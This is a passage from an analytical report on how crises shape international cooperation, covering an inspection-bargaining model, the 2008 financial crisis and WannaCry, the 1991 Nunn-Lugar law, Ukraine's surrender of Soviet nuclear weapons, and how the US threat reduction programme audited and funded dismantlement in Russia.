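| Crisis, with distrust unchanged | −4 | 8 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Crisis, with more distrust | −4 | 12 | 0.5 | No |

The tipping point doubles to h = 11.25 when the payoff of no deal is −4. The outcome depends on whether the fear of having no agreement grows faster than the fear of the inspectors.

A crisis can also make a previously possible deal impossible. A state with h = 4 and a no-deal payoff of −1 accepts p up to 0.75. If a hostile incident triples h to 12 and nothing else changes, the limit falls to 0.25. A disaster may also show states how powerful a weapon is. If the payoff of undetected cheating doubles from 10 to 20, deterrence requires a p of 0.72 instead of 0.53. In the second row of the table, only inspection levels from 0.72 to 0.75 would then both deter cheating and be accepted.

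Fear also fades after a crisis. Suppose the state in the second row agrees to inspection at p = 0.6. Its payoff is 2 − 4.8 = −2.8, which is better than the −4 it would get with no deal during the crisis. Once its leaders relax and the payoff of no deal returns to −1, they would rather have no deal, and this is true at every level of inspection that would deter cheating. A deal made in fear therefore lasts only if something else changes. For example, leaving might become damaging, or the inspections might prove less harmful than the state expected.

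### The financial crisis and the WannaCry attack

Wilkinson and colleagues studied three crises outside AI to learn why some crises lead to lasting rules and others don't. Drawing on published material and 2025 interviews with crisis experts, they identified four factors. People have to frame the event as a collective problem, and someone with legitimate authority has to take charge. They also need existing pathways for action, such as laws, forums or emergency procedures. The main actors' incentives must be aligned well enough for the reforms to survive after the emergency.

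All four were present in the financial crisis of 2007–08, which began in the US mortgage market and spread through the world's banks. More than $2 trillion in asset value disappeared. Every major economy had failing banks and frozen credit, so none could treat the crisis as a rival's problem. Chatham House also stresses that experts understood how the panic was spreading. Central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and emergency powers to respond, and they lent to banks, guaranteed their debts and bailed them out.

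After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20, a group of large economies, became the main forum for economic cooperation. Governments set up the Financial Stability Board to oversee the financial system and agreed on Basel III, a set of rules on how much capital banks must hold. Regulators also began to score the largest banks by their importance to the world economy, and banks that score high enough automatically face stricter supervision. Poorer countries hurt by the crisis had little influence on these decisions. The reforms were large, but whether they succeeded is still disputed.

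WannaCry led to much less. In May 2017 this ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It hit over a third of the trusts that run Britain's National Health Service, forcing hospitals to cancel operations and costing the service £92 million. Worldwide losses came to around $8 billion. By the evening of the first day, a security researcher had stopped the spread by buying an internet domain name. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

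Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but there was little new international governance. Wilkinson and colleagues think this was because no institution had the jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism to act. That may be right, but other reasons are possible. The attack ended quickly and was simple to remedy, and investigators later attributed it to a group linked to North Korea. Governments could treat it as a crime by a hostile state and a failure to update software, neither of which obviously called for a treaty.

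According to the study, WannaCry also helped clarify that hospitals and other critical infrastructure are off limits to state hackers. A footnote dates the relevant United Nations norms to as early as 2015, two years before the attack. WannaCry therefore can't have been their origin, though it may have strengthened support for them, and governments did reaffirm them later.

The third case is COVID-19, which the researchers treat as a failure of international cooperation. Including a failure makes the study more informative than a list of successes, but three cases are still weak evidence for a general rule. Four factors, each present or absent, can combine in sixteen ways, and three cases cover at most three. If the factors tend to appear together, as they did in the financial crisis, nobody can tell which of them mattered.

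With only three cases, a factor could also match the outcomes by coincidence. A factor assigned by coin flips has a one in eight chance of matching all three, and a researcher who considered ten such factors would have about a 74 percent chance of finding at least one that fits. The researchers also knew how each crisis had turned out when they judged whether its framing was clear or its authority legitimate. Their list of conditions is also inconsistent. They explain the response to the financial crisis with four conditions (harm shared equally, existing institutions, clarity about the cause, and concentrated authority), but their conclusion lists five, including technical innovation.

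The study is most useful as a source of hypotheses. The most convincing is that existing institutions matter, because it has a clear mechanism: the political window after a crisis usually closes before governments can build a new institution. Testing this hypothesis would require many more crises, chosen without regard to what followed them.

### Evidence from larger samples

Economic crises are common enough that researchers have studied their effects on cooperation statistically. These studies compare crisis years with calm years, which case studies of crises usually leave out.

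The best evidence that shared harm matters comes from trade. In *Cooperation in Hard Times*, Davis and Pelc (2017) used product-level data from 1996 to 2011 to study when governments opened investigations that can lead to extra import duties. They scored each country's economic troubles from 0 to 6, with one point for each problem, such as a banking crisis, a currency crisis or a default. They also measured how badly the rest of the world was doing, giving large economies more weight. Their controls included import volumes and exchange rates.

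A severe crisis at home raised the chance of an investigation by about 10 percentage points when the rest of the world was calm. When the crisis was severe both at home and abroad, the chance was about 2 percentage points lower than with no crisis. The estimates for these extreme cases are very uncertain, but the pattern is clear. For a country in deep trouble, a one-standard-deviation worsening of conditions abroad cut the predicted probability of an investigation by 40 percent.

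Davis and Pelc attribute this to fear of retaliation. When every country is under pressure to protect its industries, one that raises trade barriers is likely to prompt others to do the same, and weak economies are least able to withstand a trade war. In November 2008 the G20 governments pledged to reject protectionism, and most largely kept to it. This was real cooperation, because they held back from measures that trade law allowed. It was also easy to monitor, because import duties are public and governments could check on each other without inspecting secret sites. A shared nuclear danger might create the same wish for restraint, but cooperation could still fail over inspections.

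Crises can also lead to formal agreements, sometimes for domestic reasons. Mansfield and Milner (2018), in *The Domestic Politics of Preferential Trade Agreements in Hard Times*, studied which pairs of countries signed trade agreements each year from 1962 to 2011 and found that democracies were more likely to sign during downturns. Mansfield and Milner argue that leaders want to show voters that the bad economy isn't their fault. Democratic leaders who signed agreements in hard times also stayed in office longer than those who didn't, which fits this explanation, although more capable leaders may be better at both signing agreements and staying in office.

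Some effects of a crisis may appear too late to fit the idea of a short window for cooperation. In *The Short and Long(er) of It*, Haftel, Wajner and Eran (2020) followed thirty regional economic organisations over four decades. The organisations did not gain new tasks or stronger structures right after an economic crisis, but they did in later years. The researchers argue that protectionism, nationalism and political instability hinder cooperation at first, and that governments and the public later come to see more value in it. A historian who looks only at the first year or two may therefore miss the effect, but the longer the delay, the more other causes could account for the change.

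Some shocks destroy cooperation. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39 percent, no longer existed. Many ended during geopolitical conflicts, including the two world wars. Security organisations ended more often than average, usually during upheavals, and states tended not to replace them. Technical and scientific bodies were much more durable, and states often replaced those that did end.

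Her study is the only one of the four that covers security, and its results are the least encouraging. It counts only organisations with at least three member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat, so it leaves out hotlines and two-country programmes such as Nunn-Lugar. The other three cover trade and regional economic cooperation. None of them measures how often a disaster involving a dangerous technology leads to an agreement, and there have been too few such disasters for the same methods to work well.

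### Whether crises only speed things up

Crises may get too much credit for changes in policy. The Financial Stability Board replaced an earlier body, the Financial Stability Forum, and Basel III was the third set of rules in a series. Britain founded its National Cyber Security Centre before WannaCry. Birkland himself writes that focusing events can break deadlocks or accelerate existing trends, but don't create new policies on their own.

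Speed can matter a lot, however, when an agreement is meant to prevent a catastrophe. If each year without a safeguard carries a 2 percent risk of disaster, adopting it ten years earlier avoids a risk of about 18 percent, assuming the safeguard works. A deadlock also may not end on its own. Congress had failed to pass oil-spill legislation for fourteen years before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and nothing guaranteed that it would have succeeded in the fifteenth without the spill. Still, we can rarely tell from a single case whether a proposal would eventually have passed without a crisis.

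Crises may also push governments to act alone. A government can pass its own law without waiting for a rival's consent, and voters want quick action. The United States responded to the financial crisis with its own major banking law, the Dodd-Frank Act, and Britain's reforms after WannaCry were also national. Judging by the trade data, this is the usual response when only one country is in trouble, but it is less likely when many countries are in trouble together and can hurt each other by acting alone. National measures can also put international ones into effect, as when national regulators apply Basel III.

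A crisis may also produce bad rules. Leaders in a hurry may adopt whatever proposal is available, even if it doesn't fit the problem, and the states with the most power at that moment can write rules that suit themselves. Wilkinson and colleagues agree that crises have not reliably led to good governance, but they argue that the outcome depends on preparation, because a government with a carefully drafted plan doesn't have to improvise. However, the people who prepare most thoroughly may be those with the most to gain, and a plan drafted years earlier may address the previous danger rather than the new one.

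## How cooperation on Soviet nuclear weapons began in 1991

In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials held President Mikhail Gorbachev captive for several days while they tried to seize power. The coup failed, but it left foreign governments unsure who had controlled the country's 25,000 to 30,000 nuclear weapons during those days.

Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the US Senate's Armed Services Committee, was at a conference in Budapest when the news broke, he recalled in *Sen. Sam Nunn*, an interview by Budjeryn (2017). Andrei Kokoshin, a friend from earlier exchanges between legislators, called from Moscow and urged him to come, and the Soviet ambassador brought a visa to his hotel within half an hour. In Moscow, Nunn asked Gorbachev whether he had kept full control of the nuclear arsenal during his captivity, and Gorbachev, for the first time in their meetings, did not answer.

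Nunn already worried about the people who guard nuclear weapons. When he visited NATO bases in the mid-1970s, officers told him in confidence about drug use, drinking and low morale among the American troops guarding the weapons after the defeat in Vietnam. He expected the loss of an empire to affect Soviet soldiers far more. He and his staff began work on a bill on the flight home in 1991.

*Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked* (Blanton and Savranskaya, 2016) includes a secret CIA list from September 1991 showing 3,429 strategic (long-range) warheads outside Russia. Tactical (short-range) warheads were scattered even more widely. In December, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney said on television that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent of their weapons, they could still lose as many as 250. He was only calculating one percent of 25,000 weapons, though Blanton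 and Savranskaya call this a prediction.

### Two bills in two weeks

Nunn and Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, first proposed spending $1 billion of defence money on the Soviet Union. Their plan was to help dismantle weapons, provide humanitarian aid, convert arms factories, and house discharged officers. They added it to the annual defence bill in early November but had to remove it on 13 November.

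The plan was cut mostly for domestic reasons, according to *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon's Bill*, in the Los Angeles Times. Times were hard, and a Democrat had just won an upset Senate victory in Pennsylvania by stressing needs at home. Conservative Republicans started the opposition, but Democratic leaders were also accusing President George H. W. Bush of neglecting Americans. Bush's officials said they had "no objection" to the plan but would go no further. Colleagues told Nunn that they agreed with him but that their constituents wanted help first.

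Eight days later, 15 senators from both parties tried again with a narrower plan, the newspaper reported in *Funds Sought to Control Soviet 'Loose Nukes'*. Richard Lugar, a Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, led them. On the same day, Harvard researchers released a study of how a Soviet breakup could affect the arsenal. They estimated that without American help the Soviets could dismantle about 2,000 weapons a year, so dismantling the roughly 15,000 in question would take seven years or more. Ashton Carter, one of the researchers, briefed Nunn and Lugar, then a larger group of senators, and worked with their staff on the bill.

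The new version allowed up to $500 million and dropped the humanitarian aid and the retraining of soldiers. The Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991) shows how its supporters answered the remaining objections. Robert Byrd, chairman of the Appropriations Committee, had voted against foreign aid for years and wanted his West Virginia voters to know that this was not foreign aid. Nunn agreed that it was spending on American security. Paul Sarbanes of Maryland added that leaving the weapons intact could cost the defence budget far more.

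Others asked why taxpayers should support an enemy. The amendment let the president spend the money only if the Soviets were investing heavily in the work themselves, keeping to their arms control agreements and not replacing the weapons they destroyed. It also left him free to spend nothing. Because any spending would be Bush's choice, opponents could attack him for sending money abroad. Bob Dole, the Republican leader, said such criticism would be unfair once the Senate had voted for the money, and the Democrat Al Gore agreed.

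The Senate passed the amendment by 86 votes to 8 on 25 November, twelve days after the first plan was withdrawn. The House followed by voice vote, and on 12 December Bush signed the law, which allowed him to use up to $400 million of existing defence money. Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that later called the programme wasteful, acknowledges that the firmest opponents of foreign aid saw the value of the emergency effort in 1991.

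Congress took the lead throughout. When Byrd asked during the debate whether the administration supported the amendment, Dole replied that they did not yet know. Nunn had sent copies of it to the White House and the main departments but had received no statement of support. He expected one only after a resounding vote in favour. In his account, the Bush administration eventually supported the programme, but it gained real momentum only under President Clinton.

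Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, asked how much private foundations had contributed, since the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation had paid for the Harvard research. Many of the accounts he reviewed treat the failed first plan as something like a scientific control. In their view, the difference a few weeks later was that Nunn had gained a Republican partner and senators had heard Carter's briefing. But the plan had also become smaller and narrower, Soviet officials had been making their own case in Washington, and the parties had called a truce. These changes came within two weeks of one another, so nobody can separate their effects.

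Hours after the vote on weapons, the Senate voted 87 to 7 for another $200 million to fly food and medicine to Soviet cities, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid*. So food aid alone can't have caused the first plan to fail. Together, the two amendments restored most of the money that had been politically impossible to approve earlier in the month.

### Why Moscow accepted

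Soviet officials asked for the help. A deputy minister from the atomic energy ministry led a group of scientists to Washington, where they told senators that they needed money and technical assistance to dismantle weapons they had already agreed to give up. Lugar recalled in an interview with the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that Russians had told him much the same. The Soviet economy was collapsing. Senator David Boren, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, cited estimates that output would fall by about 30 percent that year and said that even military units were short of food.

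Russia's new leaders also wanted every former Soviet warhead to be in Russia, and the US government agreed. Some Pentagon officials thought a nuclear-armed Ukraine would be a useful check on Russia, but James Baker, the secretary of state, saw only danger in nuclear rivalry between Russia and its neighbours, and nobody in the government challenged him. In January 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, told Baker that Russia was also considering disabling the missiles in the other republics by swapping a minor component during routine maintenance.

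The Russian objections were about secrecy and control. In March 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, warned Yeltsin in a letter that the Americans meant to inventory all Russian nuclear weapons and then bring them under US control. His warning shows the monitoring trade-off from the Russian side. Primakov suggested turning to Europeans instead, but he accepted that some agreements with the Americans could benefit both countries, especially on limiting environmental damage from destroying weapons.

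How supporters of the programme overcame such fears in Moscow is less clear than how Nunn and Lugar won over the Senate, because many of the documents are still secret. The National Security Archive credits officials in the foreign and defence ministries who favoured radical arms control. They had a strong practical argument, since the Americans were offering to pay for something Russia wanted anyway. Moscow had already decided to scrap many of these weapons, so help dismantling them probably seemed less threatening than inspection of the forces it planned to keep.

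### How three new states gave up their weapons

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, its strategic nuclear weapons were in four countries. The figures below for the three outside Russia come from *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011), a history by an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations.

| Country | Main strategic weapons in 1991 | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Removal |
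|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | 81 mobile missiles with one warhead each | 1993 | 45 missiles gone by the end of 1994, the rest soon after |
| Kazakhstan | 104 missiles with up to 10 warheads each, 40 bombers | February 1994 | All bombers and 44 missiles gone by the end of 1994 |
| Ukraine | 176 missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers | Late 1994 | Last warhead gone by June 1996 |

Belarus gave Moscow little trouble. Kazakhstan's president hesitated in early 1992 but by May had returned to his original preference for non-nuclear status. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which Gorbachev and Bush had signed in July 1991, helped in his case. It required the Soviet side to halve its 308 silos for the largest type of missile, and eliminating the 104 in Kazakhstan achieved two thirds of that cut.

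Ukraine was a much harder case. It had about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined, and some 2,500 tactical ones. By both governments' accounts, it could not launch the missiles alone, because a launch required orders from both Russian headquarters and the Ukrainian president. Largely because of Chernobyl, Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, had declared in July 1990 that the country would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons. But after independence, many politicians came to see the weapons as protection against Russia, or at least as something to trade.

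The tactical weapons left first. In March 1992 President Leonid Kravchuk halted the shipments, saying he had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling the weapons it received. They resumed within a month, after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians watch the dismantling and Ukraine dropped its demand for international supervision. In May, Kravchuk told a press conference in Washington that about half the weapons had gone. The next day he said all of them had gone, except those of the disputed Black Sea Fleet.

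The Soviet Union had signed START I but no longer existed, so its four nuclear successor states, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, took over its obligations under the treaty in the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear states as soon as possible. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, added a letter pledging to eliminate all nuclear weapons in Ukraine within seven years. The protocol also recognised Ukraine as a successor to the Soviet Union, a status that mattered to Ukraine and that Russia has acknowledged in no other legal document.

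The promises then stalled. Russia's parliament ruled that START I could take effect only after the other three had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Ukraine held out for better terms. In July 1993 Ukraine's parliament voted 226 to 15 for a doctrine claiming ownership of the weapons, and Russia's parliament declared Sevastopol, a Ukrainian port, a Russian city. Russian diplomats argued that a state that owned nuclear weapons could not join the treaty as a non-nuclear one. The Americans largely avoided the ownership question by arguing that Ukraine was entitled to the economic value of the uranium, whoever owned the warheads.

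Washington had made some of this worse. Pifer suggests that Washington's fixation on the weapons may have made them more valuable to Ukraine as a bargaining chip. Washington had also refused to pay for dismantling them until Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, approved the Lisbon Protocol and joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In June 1993 it dropped that condition and offered to start paying once Ukraine began removing warheads from its missiles.

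In September 1993 Yeltsin and Kravchuk announced a bilateral deal at Massandra, in Crimea. It collapsed almost immediately, partly because the two sides disagreed about whether Ukraine had agreed to transfer "all" the weapons, a word that one of Kravchuk's advisers reportedly struck out. The United States then joined the talks directly. Russia was content with this because the Americans also wanted the weapons out, and Ukraine was content because it hoped a third party would help it get better terms from its stronger neighbour.

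In the Trilateral Statement of 14 January 1994, Ukraine agreed to send all its strategic warheads to Russia. In return, Russia would supply Ukrainian power reactors with fuel rods containing low-enriched uranium equivalent in value to the highly enriched uranium in the warheads, minus the cost of converting it. Nunn-Lugar money would help pay for destroying the missiles, silos and bombers, and the United States also provided money to start the fuel deliveries. Ukraine would receive promises about its security once it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

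Those promises became the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, in which the United States, Britain and Russia pledged to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use or threaten force against it. American officials had assembled the text from commitments their government had already made elsewhere, and they kept it from being legally binding so that it would not need the Senate's consent. They also insisted on the word "assurances", because "guarantees" suggested a duty to fight. Pifer recalls in Averre (2026), *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can't Make Same Mistake with Putin*, that the Russian and Ukrainian versions did say "guarantees", and that he was instructed to have both delegations state on the record that they understood the word to mean "assurances", as in the English text.

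### Was Ukraine wise to agree?

Russia broke its promises by seizing Crimea in 2014 and launching a full invasion in 2022. Many Ukrainians now regret giving up the weapons, and so do some of the people who pressed them to do it. Clinton said in 2023 that he regretted his part. In December 2026 he wrote that Ukrainians had kept their word and had every right to expect the same of the others, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine kept its word* (2026).

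The main defence of the decision is that Ukraine had no usable deterrent to keep. Shortly after independence, officers of the rocket army in Ukraine explained to officials what an independent nuclear force would need. Ukraine would have had to build its own launch controls. The warheads lasted 10 to 15 years at most and needed regular supplies of tritium, a radioactive gas that boosts the explosion and decays over time. Ukraine had no test site and no data from Soviet tests. An independent force would have cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, while the economy was shrinking.

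In a Russian assessment from September 1994, Vitaly Kataev wrote that the permitted life of a warhead was 12 years and that those in Ukraine were at least five to eight years old, which would leave even the newest with no more than about seven years. He advised Moscow to stop asking for the weapons, because he expected that Ukraine would soon be begging Russia to take them and would have to pay. He had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the Ukrainian officers' estimate was similar. If both were right, Ukraine's bargaining position was weakening every year, which was a good reason to sell by 1994.

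*Budapest Memorandum Myths*, which Pifer wrote for Stanford's CISAC in 2024, adds that a nuclear-armed Ukraine would have lost Western loans, aid and political ties. It says Russia might also have attacked at once, and that a first strike could have destroyed most of the weapons. Pifer helped negotiate the deal he is defending, and he admits that such alternative histories are speculative. The technical case against keeping the Soviet warheads for long is strong, but it is weaker against the idea that Ukraine, which had built some of the missiles, could eventually have made its own warheads if it had been willing to become poor and isolated.

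It is harder to say whether Ukraine could have obtained more in exchange for giving up the weapons. Ukrainian negotiators asked what Washington would do if Russia broke its word. Pifer says the Americans replied that the United States would act but would not send troops. He says nobody discussed specific steps because Yeltsin accepted Ukraine's borders. He concedes that Ukraine would almost certainly have demanded more if it had foreseen what Russia did in 2014, but says the United States and Britain would have refused. Leonid Kuchma, who signed the memorandum as Ukraine's president, told Averre that he could not have foreseen how Russia would change under Vladimir Putin. He now wants any new agreement to specify who does what in each situation.

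### What the crisis caused and what it hastened

Much of what happened in 1991 was under way before the August coup. The superpowers had signed START I in July, and Ukraine had renounced nuclear weapons a year earlier. Nunn already knew Kokoshin from years of meetings. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Harvard study took six months, so the researchers must have started it before the coup. History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) describes the reciprocal nuclear cuts that Bush and Gorbachev announced that autumn, which fit the same trend. But those cuts came a month or more after the coup, so they can't show what would have happened without it.

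The Soviet breakup created the problem that the law addressed. While a stable Soviet government held the weapons, it had no reason to ask Americans for help guarding them, and Congress had no reason to pay for it. But the coup alone was not enough to get the law passed. The first plan failed almost three months after the coup, when the danger was much the same as on the day the second plan passed.

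Alarm about the Soviet weapons spread through private briefings to a few dozen legislators, and it led to action because the two parties agreed not to punish each other for acting on it. This was not a focusing event like the Exxon Valdez spill, which produced the American oil-spill law. The weapons had hurt nobody, television had little to show, and public opinion was pushing Congress not to act.

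Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar law without the Harvard study, but almost certainly not as fast. Nunn himself feared that a bill delayed until 1992 would fail because of election-year politics. It is less certain how much the speed mattered. The tactical weapons, which senators feared most because they were small and widely scattered, were all back in Russia by the middle of 1992. Bush and Yeltsin didn't sign the first framework agreement for Nunn-Lugar projects until 17 June, after the withdrawal from Ukraine was complete. American money therefore can't have done much to return those weapons to Russia, though the prospect of it may have helped. When Kravchuk stopped the shipments in March 1992, Baker publicly implied that American aid depended on the new states keeping their nuclear promises.

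## How the US threat reduction programme worked

The Defense Department needed two agreements before it could spend Nunn-Lugar money in a former Soviet state. An umbrella agreement between the two governments set the rules on liability, tax, access and audit for every project. Under it, the department and a ministry in that state signed an implementing agreement that listed the help and money available. Contractors, most of them American, then supplied equipment or did the work, and American officials checked how the recipients used the help.

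Bush and Yeltsin signed the umbrella agreement with Russia in June 1992. Half of the fourteen articles in the *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992) put duties on Russia alone. (SSD stands for "safe, secure dismantlement".) The United States promised only what Congress chose to fund, and either side could leave with 90 days' notice.

### A rocket-fuel plant from start to finish

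Many Soviet missiles ran on a toxic liquid fuel that Russians call heptyl, which crews had to drain before scrapping a missile. Russia asked for help disposing of 30,000 tonnes of heptyl and 123,000 tonnes of oxidiser, the chemical that makes the fuel burn. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002) describes what happened next.

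In August 1993 the department signed an implementing agreement with Russia's Committee for Defence Industries. It offered eight mobile incinerators and 220 tanker railcars, while Russia had to provide only technical specifications. The following April the two sides agreed by letter that the Americans would hold a competition to find a cleaner method instead of sending incinerators. Thiokol, an American company, won the contract in April 1995 and began work on a plant at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, to turn heptyl into a commercial product. The department also sent 125 flatbed railcars, 670 tank containers and seven cranes. It eventually paid for some equipment and infrastructure that Russia had agreed to finance.

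American auditors visited three times between 1996 and 1999. They noted the containers' condition and compared their serial numbers with a list. They had no safe way to open the containers, so they relied on Russian officials to tell them what was inside. They also had no right to see the rail records or the army's fuel tanks. The visits stopped after June 1999 because the governments had not agreed on new procedures.

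In January 2002, with the heptyl plant almost ready for testing, Russian space officials mentioned in informal talks that the heptyl would not be available. Russia had been using it to launch commercial satellites. By July the Americans had spent $95.5 million on this plant and an unfinished oxidiser plant, most of it before the talks. They spent at least another $41.7 million on moving and storing the fuel. They cancelled the oxidiser plant that summer and decided in 2003 to dismantle the heptyl plant for salvage.

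Russian officials had warned the Americans in December 1992 that they planned to use some of the heptyl for space launches, though they estimated only 3,000 tonnes. In September 1993, a month after the implementing agreement, the United States helped to create this competing use by signing another agreement that let Russia into the commercial launch business. But no document required Russia to deliver any fuel to the plant. The fuel belonged to the defence ministry, not to the Russian agency in charge of the project.

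The plant was a waste of money, but the fuel still came out of the missiles, and burning it in satellite launches disposed of it just as well. The failure therefore hurt the programme's reputation much more than it hurt disarmament.

*Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a similar failure at Votkinsk, where the department spent almost $100 million designing a plant to destroy solid-fuel rocket motors. Residents had protested against the original site at Perm, and Votkinsk residents protested too, but project managers didn't list the land permit as a risk until April 2002. The regional government refused to grant the permit, and the plant was never built.

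After these failures, the department began writing down what each side had to do and approving projects one phase at a time. It also became more willing to stop work. In 2004, for example, it halted new construction at a chemical weapons destruction plant at Shchuch'ye for about three months, until Russia stopped insisting on unnecessary changes to a boiler house.

### What the rules cost in time

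Liability caused the longest dispute. Under the umbrella agreement, Russia could not sue the US government or its contractors for damage to Russian property or injuries to Russian personnel, except in contract disputes. Russia also had to cover claims by anyone else. If an American contractor had spilled rocket fuel into a river, Russia would have had to compensate the people downstream.

Russia accepted these terms within months in 1992. Koch, a former US official, explains in *Cooperative Threat Reduction Negotiations* that the new state had few relevant laws or precedents, while American negotiators could work from existing defence aid agreements. Koch adds that by 1999, when the agreement was about to expire, Russia had plenty of laws and precedents and wanted changes. Russian officials complained that the liability clause would excuse even deliberate damage. An American official dismissed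 this in *Arms Control Today* as a Russian "interpretation". The text has no exception for intentional harm, so the complaint had some basis.

The talks were deadlocked for months. In mid-May 1999 the Defense Department warned its contractors that all work in Russia would stop on 17 June. Russian negotiators then proposed to apply the extension provisionally until their parliament ratified it. This kept the American terms in force without directly conflicting with Russian law. The two sides signed the day before the deadline, and work never stopped. Russia eventually got an exception for intentional harm in the narrower agreement that replaced this one in 2013, according to Inside Defense.

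The Americans and their contractors owed no Russian taxes or customs duties, but Russian officials had to process the exemptions. Russia's 2004 government reorganisation affected the committee that handled them, and equipment for the Shchuch'ye plant was held up at customs.

Each government awarded contracts under its own law, so the Defense Department followed American procurement rules and hired mostly American firms. By 2005 five of them, including Bechtel and Raytheon, ran most of the projects. Using American firms probably made the programme easier to defend in Congress, but awarding the contracts took time. In the heptyl case, a year passed between the decision to hold a competition and the award of the contract, though any contractor would have needed some time to plan a new kind of plant.

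Congress also set conditions in the 1991 law, and every year the president had to certify that each recipient was committed to them. They included paying for part of the work, complying with arms control agreements, helping the United States verify the destruction of weapons, not reusing parts of destroyed nuclear weapons in new ones, and observing human rights.

In January 2002 President George W. Bush's administration refused to certify that Russia was complying with its arms control agreements. Congress had required this certification to protect American interests, but GAO (2003) found that the refusal stopped new contracts for warhead security for eight months. This delayed work to secure the weapons that had worried Congress, including an $83 million contract for security systems at eight warhead storage sites.

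Congress delayed the Shchuch'ye plant longer, banning construction money for it in fiscal year 2000 and not granting a waiver until fiscal year 2004. The plant was meant to destroy the nerve agent stored nearby and to provide a proven method for other Russian depots (GAO 1999).

Some delays came from secrecy rather than law. Russia took more than 18 months to sign an implementing agreement on transporting and securing warheads because it didn't want to reveal the locations of storage sites it planned to close.

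### How auditors worked around secret sites

The umbrella agreement gave American officials the right to examine how Russia used their aid, "if possible at sites of their location or use". The words "if possible" allowed Russia to refuse site visits, and it almost always refused them at warhead storage sites, at least until 2003.

An earlier audit, GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2001), describes several ways the two governments eased the monitoring trade-off. For storage sites, they agreed on audits by photograph. The American team gave at least 30 days' notice and could audit each project no more than three times a year. It met Russian officials away from the site and gave them cameras, film, instructions and a unique label that had to appear in every picture. The Russians photographed the equipment, and the Americans checked the pictures against their inventory. In January 2001 the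 team accepted a photograph of a container for transporting warheads, with the label taped to its side, as proof that the container was at a storage site.

Other methods kept Americans away from the secrets. Russia moved some warhead railcars elsewhere so that American officials could look at them. Both countries tested fences, gates and sensors at a training centre in Sergiev Posad, near Moscow, instead of at a real storage site. At sensitive facilities, the department often hired local contractors. It paid a fixed price for services, and only after an American representative had accepted each stage of the work.

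These methods were practical because the Americans mostly needed to check on goods they had supplied. An aid auditor looking for a particular fire engine has an easier task than a treaty inspector, who may have to establish that no hidden missile exists anywhere. Photographs were much weaker evidence than the X-ray sensor that helped to rescue the INF Treaty, because Russian officials took them and each one showed only where an object was on one day. But weaker evidence could be enough, since a misused fire engine doesn't shift the military balance.

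GAO concluded that the department could account for at least 95 percent of the aid, but most of that aid consisted of services, which are easier to check than equipment. Equipment made up only $340 million of the $2.5 billion committed by then. Five percent of the total is $125 million, so more than a third of the equipment could have been unaccounted for without contradicting GAO's figure.

Photographs were also not enough when the department needed to design or install something. It bought 123 kilometres of security fencing for warhead storage sites at 52 locations and began delivering it in 1997. Russia's defence ministry had agreed to install the fencing at its own expense, but by spring 2002 it reported that only 42 kilometres were up. It lacked the money to hire experienced contractors, who would have cost an estimated $1 million per kilometre. The Americans would not pay for installation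 without access to the sites, which the ministry refused to give them.

The Russian Navy was far more open. US Energy Department teams had improved security at 33 of its 36 warhead sites since 1999, after visiting most of them. American officials suggested that the Navy may have been more comfortable with the Energy Department's civilian experts than the defence ministry was with military personnel. If so, access depended partly on who the inspectors were, not only on what they might see. The defence ministry finally signed an access agreement in February 2003.

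The United States spent about $335 million on a storage facility at Mayak, in the Urals, for material from dismantled warheads. It finished the facility in December 2003 without an agreement to monitor what went into it, and Russia still hadn't agreed in 2005, after more than ten years of talks. GAO had raised the problem in 1994. By going ahead anyway, the Defense Department got the facility built but gave up its best means of pressing Russia for an agreement.

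### What the programme destroyed and secured

The Defense Department published running totals of the programme's results. *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2022) gives the last totals for the original programme, as of 31 May 2013.

| Result | Total by 31 May 2013 | Stock in about 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic warheads deactivated | 7,616 | 13,300 |
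| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 926 | 1,473 |
| Missile silos eliminated | 498 | 831 |
| Submarine-launched missiles eliminated | 695 | 936 |
| Ballistic missile submarines destroyed | 33 | 48 |
| Bombers eliminated | 155 | 233 |
| Trainloads of warheads moved | 616 | – |
| Warhead storage sites with better security | 24 | – |

The centre also credits the programme with destroying more than 4,700 tons of chemical agent from Russia, Albania, Libya and Syria. Russia alone started with over 40,000 tonnes. Lugar gave different totals for the amount destroyed: 4,129 tonnes in a foreword he signed in 2014, and 2,247 tonnes in a 2016 speech.

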